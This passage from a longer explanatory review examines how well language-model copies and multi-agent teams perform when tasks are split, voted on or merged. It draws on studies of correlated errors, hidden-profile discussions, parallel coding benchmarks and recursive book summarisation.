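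The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so no copy had to plan, and besides that strategy each copy needed only the disk positions and the last move. Each step had one right answer, so a program could compare answers character by character. The errors were also close to independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. If the error rate was one in 1,000 and half of the errors were shared, about five moves would have gone wrong in both. Finally, the answer was the list of moves in order, so there was nothing to combine. When results do have to be combined, voting on each part cannot fix errors that arise only when the parts are put together.

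Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version on multiplication. It split problems recursively and used voting to choose the splits, the answers to the smallest subtasks and the combined answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Voting can therefore help when combining results too, at least where an answer is simply right or wrong.

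The method can break down on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of n pieces in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, again supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each move. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of games with 11 pieces a side, which take 143 moves, but only 16% with 12 pieces, which take 168. The model made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, and on those moves extra votes only made the wrong answer more likely to win. A million easy steps can therefore be safer than 168 steps that include a hard one, and an average error rate doesn't show whether a task has such a step.

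Pushkin and Abbé recovered many of these games by having each copy plan further ahead. When the copies disagreed about a move, the system asked for the next eight moves from the current and previous positions, so that a bad choice could lead to a visible contradiction. It then took a vote across these overlapping sequences, and o4-mini solved 76% of games with 13 pieces a side. Different moves were also hard for different models, so combining models might avoid some of the failures.

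### How alike are the mistakes?

Copies of one model often make the same choice when they get the same prompt. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of the 30 agents that began building a game together each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". This shows how little copies can vary even when they have countless options, though a branch name isn't a factual error. Anthropic warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. It expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and instructions.

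Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed in their errors more often, so better models may make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

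Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. The measured correlation of 0.39 makes nine judges worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found that the items' difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only about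 7% of the shortfall.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models fail together. With error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers measured how often pairs of models both accepted a false claim, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the judgments were read a second way, the same change in pairing raised joint errors slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Such small effects are unsurprising when individual models err often, because two such models fail together fairly often by chance.

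The same formula suggests that diversity matters more in a long chain of reliable steps. If two copies each err on 1% of steps, they fail together on 0.01% of steps when their errors are independent, 0.27% when the correlation is 0.26, and 0.37% when it is 0.36. Almost all of the joint failures then come from the correlation, so switching to a different model family, which lowers it from 0.36 to 0.26, would remove more than a quarter of them. This assumes that the correlations found on harder questions also hold for easy steps. The errors in the Tower of Hanoi run were nearly independent, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

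Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how well a larger group can do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often every model fails on the same question, which sets a ceiling for any method that chooses among their answers. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed on 5.2% of the questions, about two and a half times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. On 130 graduate-level science questions, the 52 models never all failed on the same question. The ceiling therefore has to be measured on the kind of step that the copies will actually perform, which requires knowing the right answers.

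## What is lost when each copy sees only part of the problem?

A copy can reason correctly and still go wrong because of something outside its view. In the simplest case, it lacks a fact it needs. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a system at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, where a small model can ask a stronger one for advice. The small model passes on everything it has seen, but it may never have opened the relevant file. The stronger model should then tell it to read the file and ask again, but by default often makes up a theory instead.

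Two copies can also make different choices about something their instructions leave open. Suppose each writes half of a program that stores job advertisements, and neither has been told how to store them. One copy keeps them in a list, while the other expects a dictionary, which files each advertisement under a reference number. Either would work if both halves used it, but as written, neither half can use the other's data.

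A copy may have the decisive fact and leave it out of its report. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a task in which a group has to choose between three destinations, one of them across a bridge. One agent is told that the river is just below the bridge, and another is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, so neither agent has much reason to mention its own.

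A copy can ask about a gap it notices, but copies that make conflicting choices usually don't notice the conflict, because each choice looks like an ordinary detail of the work. The agent that knows about the river doesn't know that another agent knows about a dam.

### What clashing choices cost

Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, warned that "actions carry implicit decisions". Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, measured the harm such decisions can do in 51 programming tasks. Each task required writing a class, which is a group of functions that share stored data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents wrote alternate functions without seeing the constructor, the code that sets up the shared data. With full documentation, the single agent's code passed 89% of the tests and the two agents' combined code passed 58%. When the agents were given only the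 functions' names and arguments, the figures fell to 56% and 25%.

Chacón Sartori then separated the effect of dividing the work from that of hiding the constructor. Dividing the work accounted for about 16 percentage points of the loss and hiding the constructor for about 11, so showing both agents the same information would have recovered less than half of the loss.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because one agent had instructions always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries. Without such instructions, two copies of one model might well pick the same structure, so their similarity is an advantage here, even though it makes them poor at catching each other's errors.

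The damage was also reversible. A third agent that received both conflicting halves and the full documentation produced classes that passed 89% of the tests, the same share as the single agent's. Adding an automatic report of where the halves conflicted did not raise the pass rate.

### Ten minutes each

In autumn 2018, Ought tested how well people could continue work they had not seen before. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then left notes and code for the next player, who was new to it. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. By December, 98 people had signed up. They had made 281 attempts, about 47 hours of work, and solved four of the 40 puzzles they tried.

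The low success rate is weak evidence against splitting up the work. A player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and the average puzzle received only about 70 minutes in total. Fifteen of the 40 puzzles had fewer than five attempts. Ought also notes that some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone. With inexperienced players, the relay was probably less efficient than one person working alone, but nobody compared the two rigorously.

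One player remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when the notes included a step that made sense by itself. For one puzzle about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which fitted into ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

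Players learned to spend part of their time preparing for the next person, for example by restating the problem more simply, writing tests and marking which tasks were ready to start. The longest relay, with 41 players, still failed, probably because of one wrong line of code. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was rarely enough for both.

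Relay players could in principle read everything, but in separate experiments Ought used a tree, where participants saw only their own workspace, usually for 90 seconds. They answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made the work needlessly frantic, and that limiting how much text people could read and write would be a fairer test.

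### The fact that nobody mentions

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used "hidden profile" tasks to study how groups handle unshared facts. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when the members pool their private facts. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups tend to bring up shared facts more often than private ones, and people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

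The facts about the river and the dam come from a task of this kind. Every agent knows that West City, across the bridge, has hotels with supplies; that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers; and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Two agents know about the river and the dam, a third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up North Hill.

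Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

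Anthropic explains that an agent has to recognise that its private fact is pivotal, and the others then have to trust it over an apparent consensus. Group scores alone don't show which step fails, so Li and colleagues separated the two steps using older models. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Once the facts had been stated, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents could combine them well, and their accuracy rose from 4% to 93% and from 17% to 98%, respectively.

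Milder measures helped less. On the three tasks used for other variations, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information brought them to 47%. An extra agent that summarised the discussion after every round brought GPT-4.1 to only 24% on the 18 tasks, though it brought Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71%. A summary can repeat a neglected fact only if an agent has already mentioned it. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one point with seven, although Li and colleagues had only a handful of tasks at each of those sizes.

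The researchers kept most of these tasks because GPT-4.1 agents failed them with partial information, which guaranteed low scores before discussion but not after it. People did better than GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks, but they also lost information. Human groups were right 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts.

In both tests the agents talk as equals, but copies in a task tree usually can't communicate with each other. A majority therefore can't persuade a copy to drop its fact, but the copy also never sees the remark that would have shown why the fact matters. If its subtask is to check whether a bridge is open, it may correctly answer yes without mentioning the river. The parent can ask about the river only if it suspects a problem. Yan reports that Devin's child agents don't by default pass on discoveries that other agents need, and attributes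 this to a lack of training in situations that require it. Having every copy report everything worked for four agents with a few facts each, but in a large tree it would defeat the purpose of splitting the task.

### One agent against a team, with equal thinking

A single agent that sees everything avoids these losses. But teams of agents have beaten single agents in many published comparisons, often while using far more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave both the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers.

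They start from a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that the members of a team write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof compares the best possible ways of answering from M and from C. Someone who can see C can always write the same messages and then apply whatever rule the team applies to them, so the lowest achievable error rate with C is no higher than with M. The medians are an example. Anyone who has all nine numbers can work out the three group medians, but not the other way round.

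The inequality holds for an ideal reader, but real models overlook things in long texts. It also doesn't apply when team members look up facts that the single agent never sees, because their messages then depend on more than C.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts together. An example is "Where was the founder of the company that made this car born?" The table shows average accuracy over two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue.

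| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Planner splits the question into ordered steps | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Planner splits it into parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Workers take different roles on the whole question | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Two agents answer and criticise each other | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
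| Several agents answer and a judge picks one | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent led every team by at least three percentage points. With 10,000, the teams whose members each worked on the whole question had caught up, while the two designs that split the question were still about three and four points behind. But the budget was a cap, and the single agent often stopped before reaching it. On FRAMES with Qwen3-30B, one agent used about 1,300 of its 10,000 tokens and the team with a judge used about 5,600, and both scored 26.3%.

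The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little. Tran and Kiela note that models produce no useful reasoning at that budget, and that the budget is only a guide for the two Gemini models, so a team that calls them several times gets more thinking. The biggest gap, 65% against 37%, was with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the two open models, the team that worked in ordered steps led by less than four points.

Some of the teams' errors were failures to combine their agents' results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the step-by-step team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The agent that combined the steps was told not to try to solve the question itself, which may have contributed to this. The single agent dropped a right answer in the same way on 9 of the 72.

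Every worker in these teams could see the original question, so the experiment measured only the loss from dividing the reasoning. More might be lost when copies see only a subtask.

A team can outperform a single agent when something corrupts the single agent's reasoning. Tran and Kiela tested this on Qwen3-30B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, by damaging the model's reasoning text before it answered. The single agent stayed ahead when they masked 30% of the text or replaced 30% with random tokens, but the step-by-step team did better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without removing it. Few real contexts are 70% random tokens, so the experiment doesn't establish how often teams would do better in practice.

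### Why seeing less can help

A long context can also reduce accuracy even when the text is intact. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long stretch of Shakespeare. The Shakespeare lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, and the models used 14% to 51% fewer reasoning tokens. Putting two unrelated problems in one message lowered accuracy more, by 10 to 20 points.

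The Shakespeare text didn't confuse the models about the task. When they mentioned it at all, they dismissed it as irrelevant. Their reasoning was shorter mostly because they did less checking. In one model, the first candidate answer came only 12% sooner, but the reasoning after it shrank by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. With only the problem in context, the model stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens added, it stopped in 46%, even though the reasoning up to that point was identical.

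Shorter reasoning can be nearly as accurate. The study's largest cut in reasoning length, 74%, lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score on a set of science questions by less than one point. The losses on the olympiad problems were mainly on the harder ones, where rechecking is more likely to matter.

Isolation can also change what a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate nested expressions and keep only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps give 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. One model received the full record of the calculation so far, while the other received only the current subtask and the answers returned by its subtasks.

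| Length of calculation, relative to the longest in training | Full record | Current subtask only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

A model that sees the full record can learn a shortcut, such as copying a number from elsewhere in the record that happened to match the answer during training. The shortcut fails when the rest of the record changes. A model that sees only the subtask has to give the same answer to it wherever it occurs. Yang and colleagues prove that this protects the model from such failures on any subtask it has learned, provided that the right answer depends only on what the subtask contains. That condition holds for arithmetic but not for writing half of a class that shares its data with the other half.

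Code review seems to benefit from isolation too. Cognition has one agent write code and another review it, and Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. The arrangement worked best when the reviewer knew nothing of the writer's earlier work, although Yan gives no figures for that comparison. A fresh reviewer has less to read and may question an instruction that the writer followed. The writer still has to filter the reviewer's comments using what it knows about what the user wants, or the two may get stuck in a loop or do work that nobody wanted.

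### What to hand over

Developers can choose how much context to give each subtask. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts without the parent's conversation, while a "fork" inherits all of it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) compared these options with a third, in which the subagent receives a selection. The subagents did tasks such as adding up transactions, and always had enough evidence to find the answer themselves. Some also received the parent's correct conclusion, and others received that conclusion plus 32 copies of an earlier one that the parent had since corrected. Averaged over four small models, accuracy was 71.5% with the evidence alone, 94.8% with the evidence and only the correct conclusion, and 73.7% with everything, including the outdated copies.

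Results varied more between models than the averages suggest. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 66% with the evidence alone but about 47% with everything. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters almost entirely ignored the outdated notes, but only because they could compare them with the corrected note. Without the corrected note, all four models followed the outdated one 69% to 97% of the time, even though the evidence they were given pointed to the right answer. A parent that revises its conclusions after delegating a subtask can leave the subagent in the same position, with an outdated note and no correction.

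Hu and Ramachandran describe their selection as an upper limit because they knew which conclusion was correct. A parent has to guess what a subagent will need before the work begins. Shared notes and pointers reduce the guesswork by letting a copy fetch material later, but the copy still has to realise that something is missing.

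## What happened when a model summarised whole books piece by piece?

OpenAI's 2021 experiment on summarising novels was the first large test of recursive task decomposition with a language model. Earlier experiments had used algorithmic puzzles, or questions that needed only one round of splitting. Wu and colleagues chose novels because summaries of them take a long time to judge. Their labellers, the people they paid to write and rate summaries, needed more than 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarise it, which is over 50 times as long as they needed for a single subtask. In the time it takes to produce 100,000 subtask labels, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

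The model was a version of GPT-3 that could process 2,048 tokens at once, a few pages of text. A program cut each book into passages, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible, so the model only had to write summaries.

| Level | Tasks per book | Input | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| First combining level | about 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
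| Second combining level | a few | up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens |
| Root | 1 | the remaining summaries | 384 tokens |

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so each copy also received as many summaries of earlier parts from its own level as would fit. A copy working on pages 5 and 6 would see summaries of the pages before them. It had some information about what had already happened, but none about which details would matter later.

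### Training on single summaries

Labellers worked on one task in the tree at a time, either writing a summary of the text or choosing the better of two that the model had written. The same model summarised at every level of the tree. It first learned to imitate the labellers' summaries. A second model, trained on the labellers' choices, then predicted which summaries they would prefer, and reinforcement learning rewarded the first model for producing those.

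The model was rewarded only for the quality of each individual summary, so it got no extra reward for including in a leaf summary what the level above would need. Training began with the opening passages of each book, then expanded to the first subtree (those 10 to 13 passages and the task of combining their summaries), and only later to the full tree.

Wu and colleagues ran their final test on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

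Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's whole-book summaries scored well below its summaries at any single level of the tree. Just moving the boundaries between passages changed the final summary considerably.

The labellers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters and credited one with another's actions. In a summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* that scored 2, a camper crash kills Mo, who then notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. In the novel, the crash kills a girl called Finn. Wu and colleagues suspect that joining summaries end to end made such confusion worse, because a "she" in one summary can seem to refer to someone in the previous one.

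Many summaries also missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that Obama had been president. Yet the six non-fiction books in the test ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the model's average score. Six books are weak evidence, but the ranking would fit the idea that non-fiction chapters depend less on each other than a novel's chapters do.

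### Why the whole scored worse than the parts

This is partly because errors accumulate on the way up, as in the error formula above. The way the labellers judged summaries made this worse. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the copy of the model that summarised the passage was given only that passage, and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage".

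Labellers compared each summary only with its immediate input. At the next level up, that input would be the mistaken summary, so a new summary that repeated the marriage proposal would deserve full marks for accuracy, and one that left it out might even lose marks for omitting an important event.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to define each task as summarising the corresponding part of the book, with the lower-level summaries only as an aid. Labellers and models could then have checked the original text whenever the summaries were confusing or contradictory. The researchers kept the simpler version, in which the task was to summarise the summaries, because GPT-3's context was too short and the alternative would have complicated both the software and the labellers' work.

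Even with access to the original, the copies could miss a theme that is spread thinly across a book. Suppose a novel shows two people slowly falling in love through small gestures in many chapters. Each gesture is too minor for a chapter summary, so every copy rightly leaves it out, and the book's main theme never reaches the root. A copy can look up a doubtful sentence, but it has no reason to look for a theme that none of its inputs mentions.

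A small experiment suggests that much of this loss comes from what the leaf subtasks ask for. Wu and colleagues reran the tree with a question about the book attached to every subtask, and told the model to report relevant information wherever it found no answer. They judged that the resulting root summaries correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This is the same remedy as asking each group for its two smallest numbers instead of its second-smallest. But it requires knowing the question in advance and rerunning the whole tree for every new one.

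### Inputs that change during training

The combining steps were also difficult to train. Their inputs are summaries from the levels below, and in the training data an earlier version of the model had usually written these. Each round of training changed how the model wrote, so when the new version ran the whole tree, its combining steps received summaries unlike those it had trained on. The mismatch is worse near the root, where inputs have passed through more levels.

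Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect systematically, but they found that more training on the leaves generally led to better-rated summaries at the first combining level. Better inputs may have outweighed the mismatch, or the model may have become better at summarising, since the same model worked at both levels.

Training on the full tree produced no better book summaries than training on the first subtree alone, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Encouragingly, a model that had practised only the lowest combining step could also do the higher ones.

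Several things could explain this. Labellers agreed less often when the input summaries were incoherent, so the training signal was noisier higher up. Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were leaves, although leaves make up almost 90% of a real tree. The best full-tree model improved at the higher levels and got worse at the lower ones, which fits this explanation, but the last model got worse at every level, which does not. Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug or chance variation between runs, and they had done little tuning of the largest models because of the cost. The result is therefore poor evidence that training cannot improve the combining steps.

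### Merging summaries or updating one

Two years later, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, had GPT-4 summarise books without any special training. They used 100 books from the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens, and found no summaries of them online that a model could have memorised. They compared two methods:

- **Merging** works as in OpenAI's tree. The model summarises each piece of the book and then merges the summaries until one is left.
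- **Running updates** need no tree. The model reads the pieces in order and revises a single summary after each one, shortening it when it gets too long.

Updating a running summary should help with context, because the model always has a summary of the story so far. But with each new piece, the model also has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the summary.

Four proofreaders read the summaries, marked whatever confused them and wrote down the questions it raised, such as who a "mysterious man" was. They marked 1,193 errors, 840 in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When a different proofreader checked the marks, they agreed with about 80%. The raw counts exaggerate the gap somewhat because the updated summaries had more sentences. The updated summaries had about 22 errors per hundred sentences, compared with about 13 in the merged ones.

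Most errors were omissions, such as a character who appeared without introduction or an action without a motive. Merging produced fewer errors of every kind except contradictions, the kind of error one would expect when copies of the model summarise different parts separately. Contradictions occurred about once per hundred sentences with either method. In one case, a man's brother married a woman who seemed to be the mother of both men.

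Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of error. Their BooookScore is the percentage of a summary's sentences in which GPT-4 finds none.

| Model | Length of each piece | Merging | Running updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 tokens | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| ChatGPT | 2,048 tokens | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

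An average book splits into three of the longer pieces instead of about 93 short ones, so the model revises its summary far less often. This removed the disadvantage of updating a running summary, but longer pieces did not improve merging.

Merging produced more coherent summaries, but when the proofreaders compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the updated one for its level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged one in 11%. They preferred the merged summary for structure, by 59% to 35%, and overall, by 54% to 44%.

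The proofreaders saw only the summaries, so they couldn't tell whether the extra details were correct or important. BooookScore has the same limitation. Claude 2 scored about 90 with long pieces, but its summary of a novel about several generations of a family left out the whole story of the first generation. The summary read smoothly because nothing in it referred to the missing part.

### Reading the whole book at once

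In 2023, GPT-4 could process about 8,000 tokens at once, so it had to summarise a book in pieces. Some models can now process a million tokens, more than almost any novel contains, and whether splitting still improves the summary is an open question. Merging summaries of the pieces and updating a running summary remain standard methods for comparison, for example in *BookAsSumQA* (2025).

In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) compared merging with one-pass reading on 194 books published after 2022. They used two versions of Llama 3.1, each with a 128,000-token context. They also tried including sentences from the book in the input to each merge, either alongside the lower-level summaries or instead of them. The table shows the larger model's results on two automatic scores out of 100. One compares the facts in a summary with those in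 an expert's summary, and the other estimates how well the book supports the summary.

| Method | Match with expert's summary | Support in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the book in one pass | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Merging | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Merging, with sentences from the book alongside | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Merging, with sentences from the book instead | 23.5 | 59.7 |

Merged summaries covered more of what the expert considered important than one-pass summaries did, but they were no better supported by the book. With the smaller model they were less well supported, scoring 55.8 against 60.7, which fits the worry that repeated merging amplifies false statements. The comparison also put one-pass reading at a disadvantage, because the average book had 133,000 tokens and Ou and Lapata had to cut the longer ones to fit.

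Adding sentences from the book is close to what Wu and colleagues wanted to do in 2021. Ou and Lapata checked the claims in the larger model's summaries of one novel by hand. About 73% were correct when the model merged summaries together with sentences from the book, compared with 59% for plain merging and 60% for one-pass reading. One book is weak evidence, but the automatic match score ranks the three versions of merging in the same order. Merging sentences without summaries did poorly because excerpts take more words than summaries to describe an event. Fewer events therefore fit into each merge, and the final summaries dwelt on casual dialogue and scenery.

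Splitting can also help when the whole text fits in the model's context. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) summarised film scripts of about 40,000 tokens with Mistral Large, whose context was big enough for them. On 50 films, summaries made by reading the script in one pass scored 54.8 for similarity to human summaries. Splitting the script into groups of eight scenes, turning the dialogue into prose and summarising each group raised the score to 62.1. Shortening the result to a set length raised it to 65.7.

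This system barely has a combining step. It joins the summaries end to end and then shortens the result, again in chunks, so for most of the process no copy of the model reads the whole story. Its high score may therefore mainly show that similarity to a human summary is a poor test of whether the parts fit together. A summary can share most of its wording with a good one and still contradict itself, for example by including a character in events after their death.

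The length of the pieces matters too. When Xu and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of 128,000 tokens, its summaries scored 0.28 with pieces of 8,000 tokens and 0.23 with pieces of 32,000. Trying each length on ten documents was enough to find the best one. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens to keep context made little difference across their tasks.

### What one-pass reading misses

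Models that read a whole book give some parts of it more weight than others. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarise 150 complete novels. They matched each sentence of these summaries, and of the novels' plot summaries on Wikipedia, to the chapters it described. Seven of the nine models favoured the later chapters more than Wikipedia's human writers did. The bias was stronger in larger models, and stronger when a model had the full text than when it had only the title and relied on memory.

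The best models left out relatively few whole chapters, however. GPT 5.4 failed to mention 17% of chapters, compared with 22% for the Wikipedia summaries and more than 40% for the smallest models. A task tree helps prevent such omissions at the leaves, because every passage gets its own summary, but a chapter can still disappear in a later merge.

Famous novels are a doubtful test because models have already learned their plots in training, so a good summary may reflect memory more than reading. In 2021, Wu and colleagues gave their model a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed, and its summary still used the name Voldemort. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics, several times from the full text and several times from memory. The same two models then judged which summaries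 were more complete. They usually preferred the summaries based on the text, but for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words, some combinations of summarising model and judging model strongly favoured the summaries written from memory.

Results differ again when the task is to find particular facts. *Gavel* (2026) tested methods for extracting a checklist of facts from the documents of long legal cases. GPT-4.1 reading everything in one pass did best. A method that went through every chunk found a very large share of the facts but scored lower overall, presumably because it also returned more wrong or irrelevant material. Among methods that let agents search the documents, assigning each agent one item worked better than assigning many items to a single agent. When the work is divided by question instead of by page, each agent can gather evidence from anywhere in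 the documents.

A system can also do as well by reading selected parts of a text as by reading all of it, at least on short texts. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) tested a system that divided each article into artificial sections and used them to select about a quarter of the text. The system answered 81% of questions correctly, which was not statistically different from the score for reading the whole article. A system that searched the text without sections got 70%. On novels, the system with sections scored below published results for GPT-4 with the whole book in context, although those results included books it was not tested on.

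None of these studies has a current model summarise the same new books both whole and piece by piece, then has people who have read the books check the summaries. Merging did better in 2025, but with older models and, in Ou and Lapata's case, with books that didn't always fit in the model's context window. Its advantage may well have shrunk as models have become better at reading long texts, but the 2026 studies of whole novels did not test merging. The case for letting the combining step consult the original text is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how much a model can read at once. A model with room for the whole book can still repeat an error, such as a false marriage proposal, if it works only from summaries.

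## How well do AI agents combine work done in parallel?

Programming is a good place to measure how well agents combine parallel work, because a set of tests can show in minutes whether the parts of a program fit together. Judging whether the parts of a book summary fit together takes a careful reader.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. Each agent reads only the description of its own feature and edits its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. When both have finished, a script merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The task counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

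Programmers wrote a joint solution to each task that passes every test, so the two features are compatible. But the features overlap, and in 77% of the tasks the programmers' separate solutions to them conflict. For comparison, a single agent also attempted both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
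| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

The two strongest models solved nearly half of the tasks when one agent had all the work, but only about a quarter when two agents each had half.

Splitting the work need not cause this many failures. In a later version of the paper by Khatua and colleagues, pairs of human developers under the same restrictions solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three. Even when each agent could add its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

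Larger groups of agents did worse. On 46 of the easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if every extra agent adds a feature that has to work, but the measured drop was steeper than this would explain if each feature succeeded independently. In that case, 68.6% with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four.

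### Why messages didn't help

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but it didn't significantly change any model's success rate.

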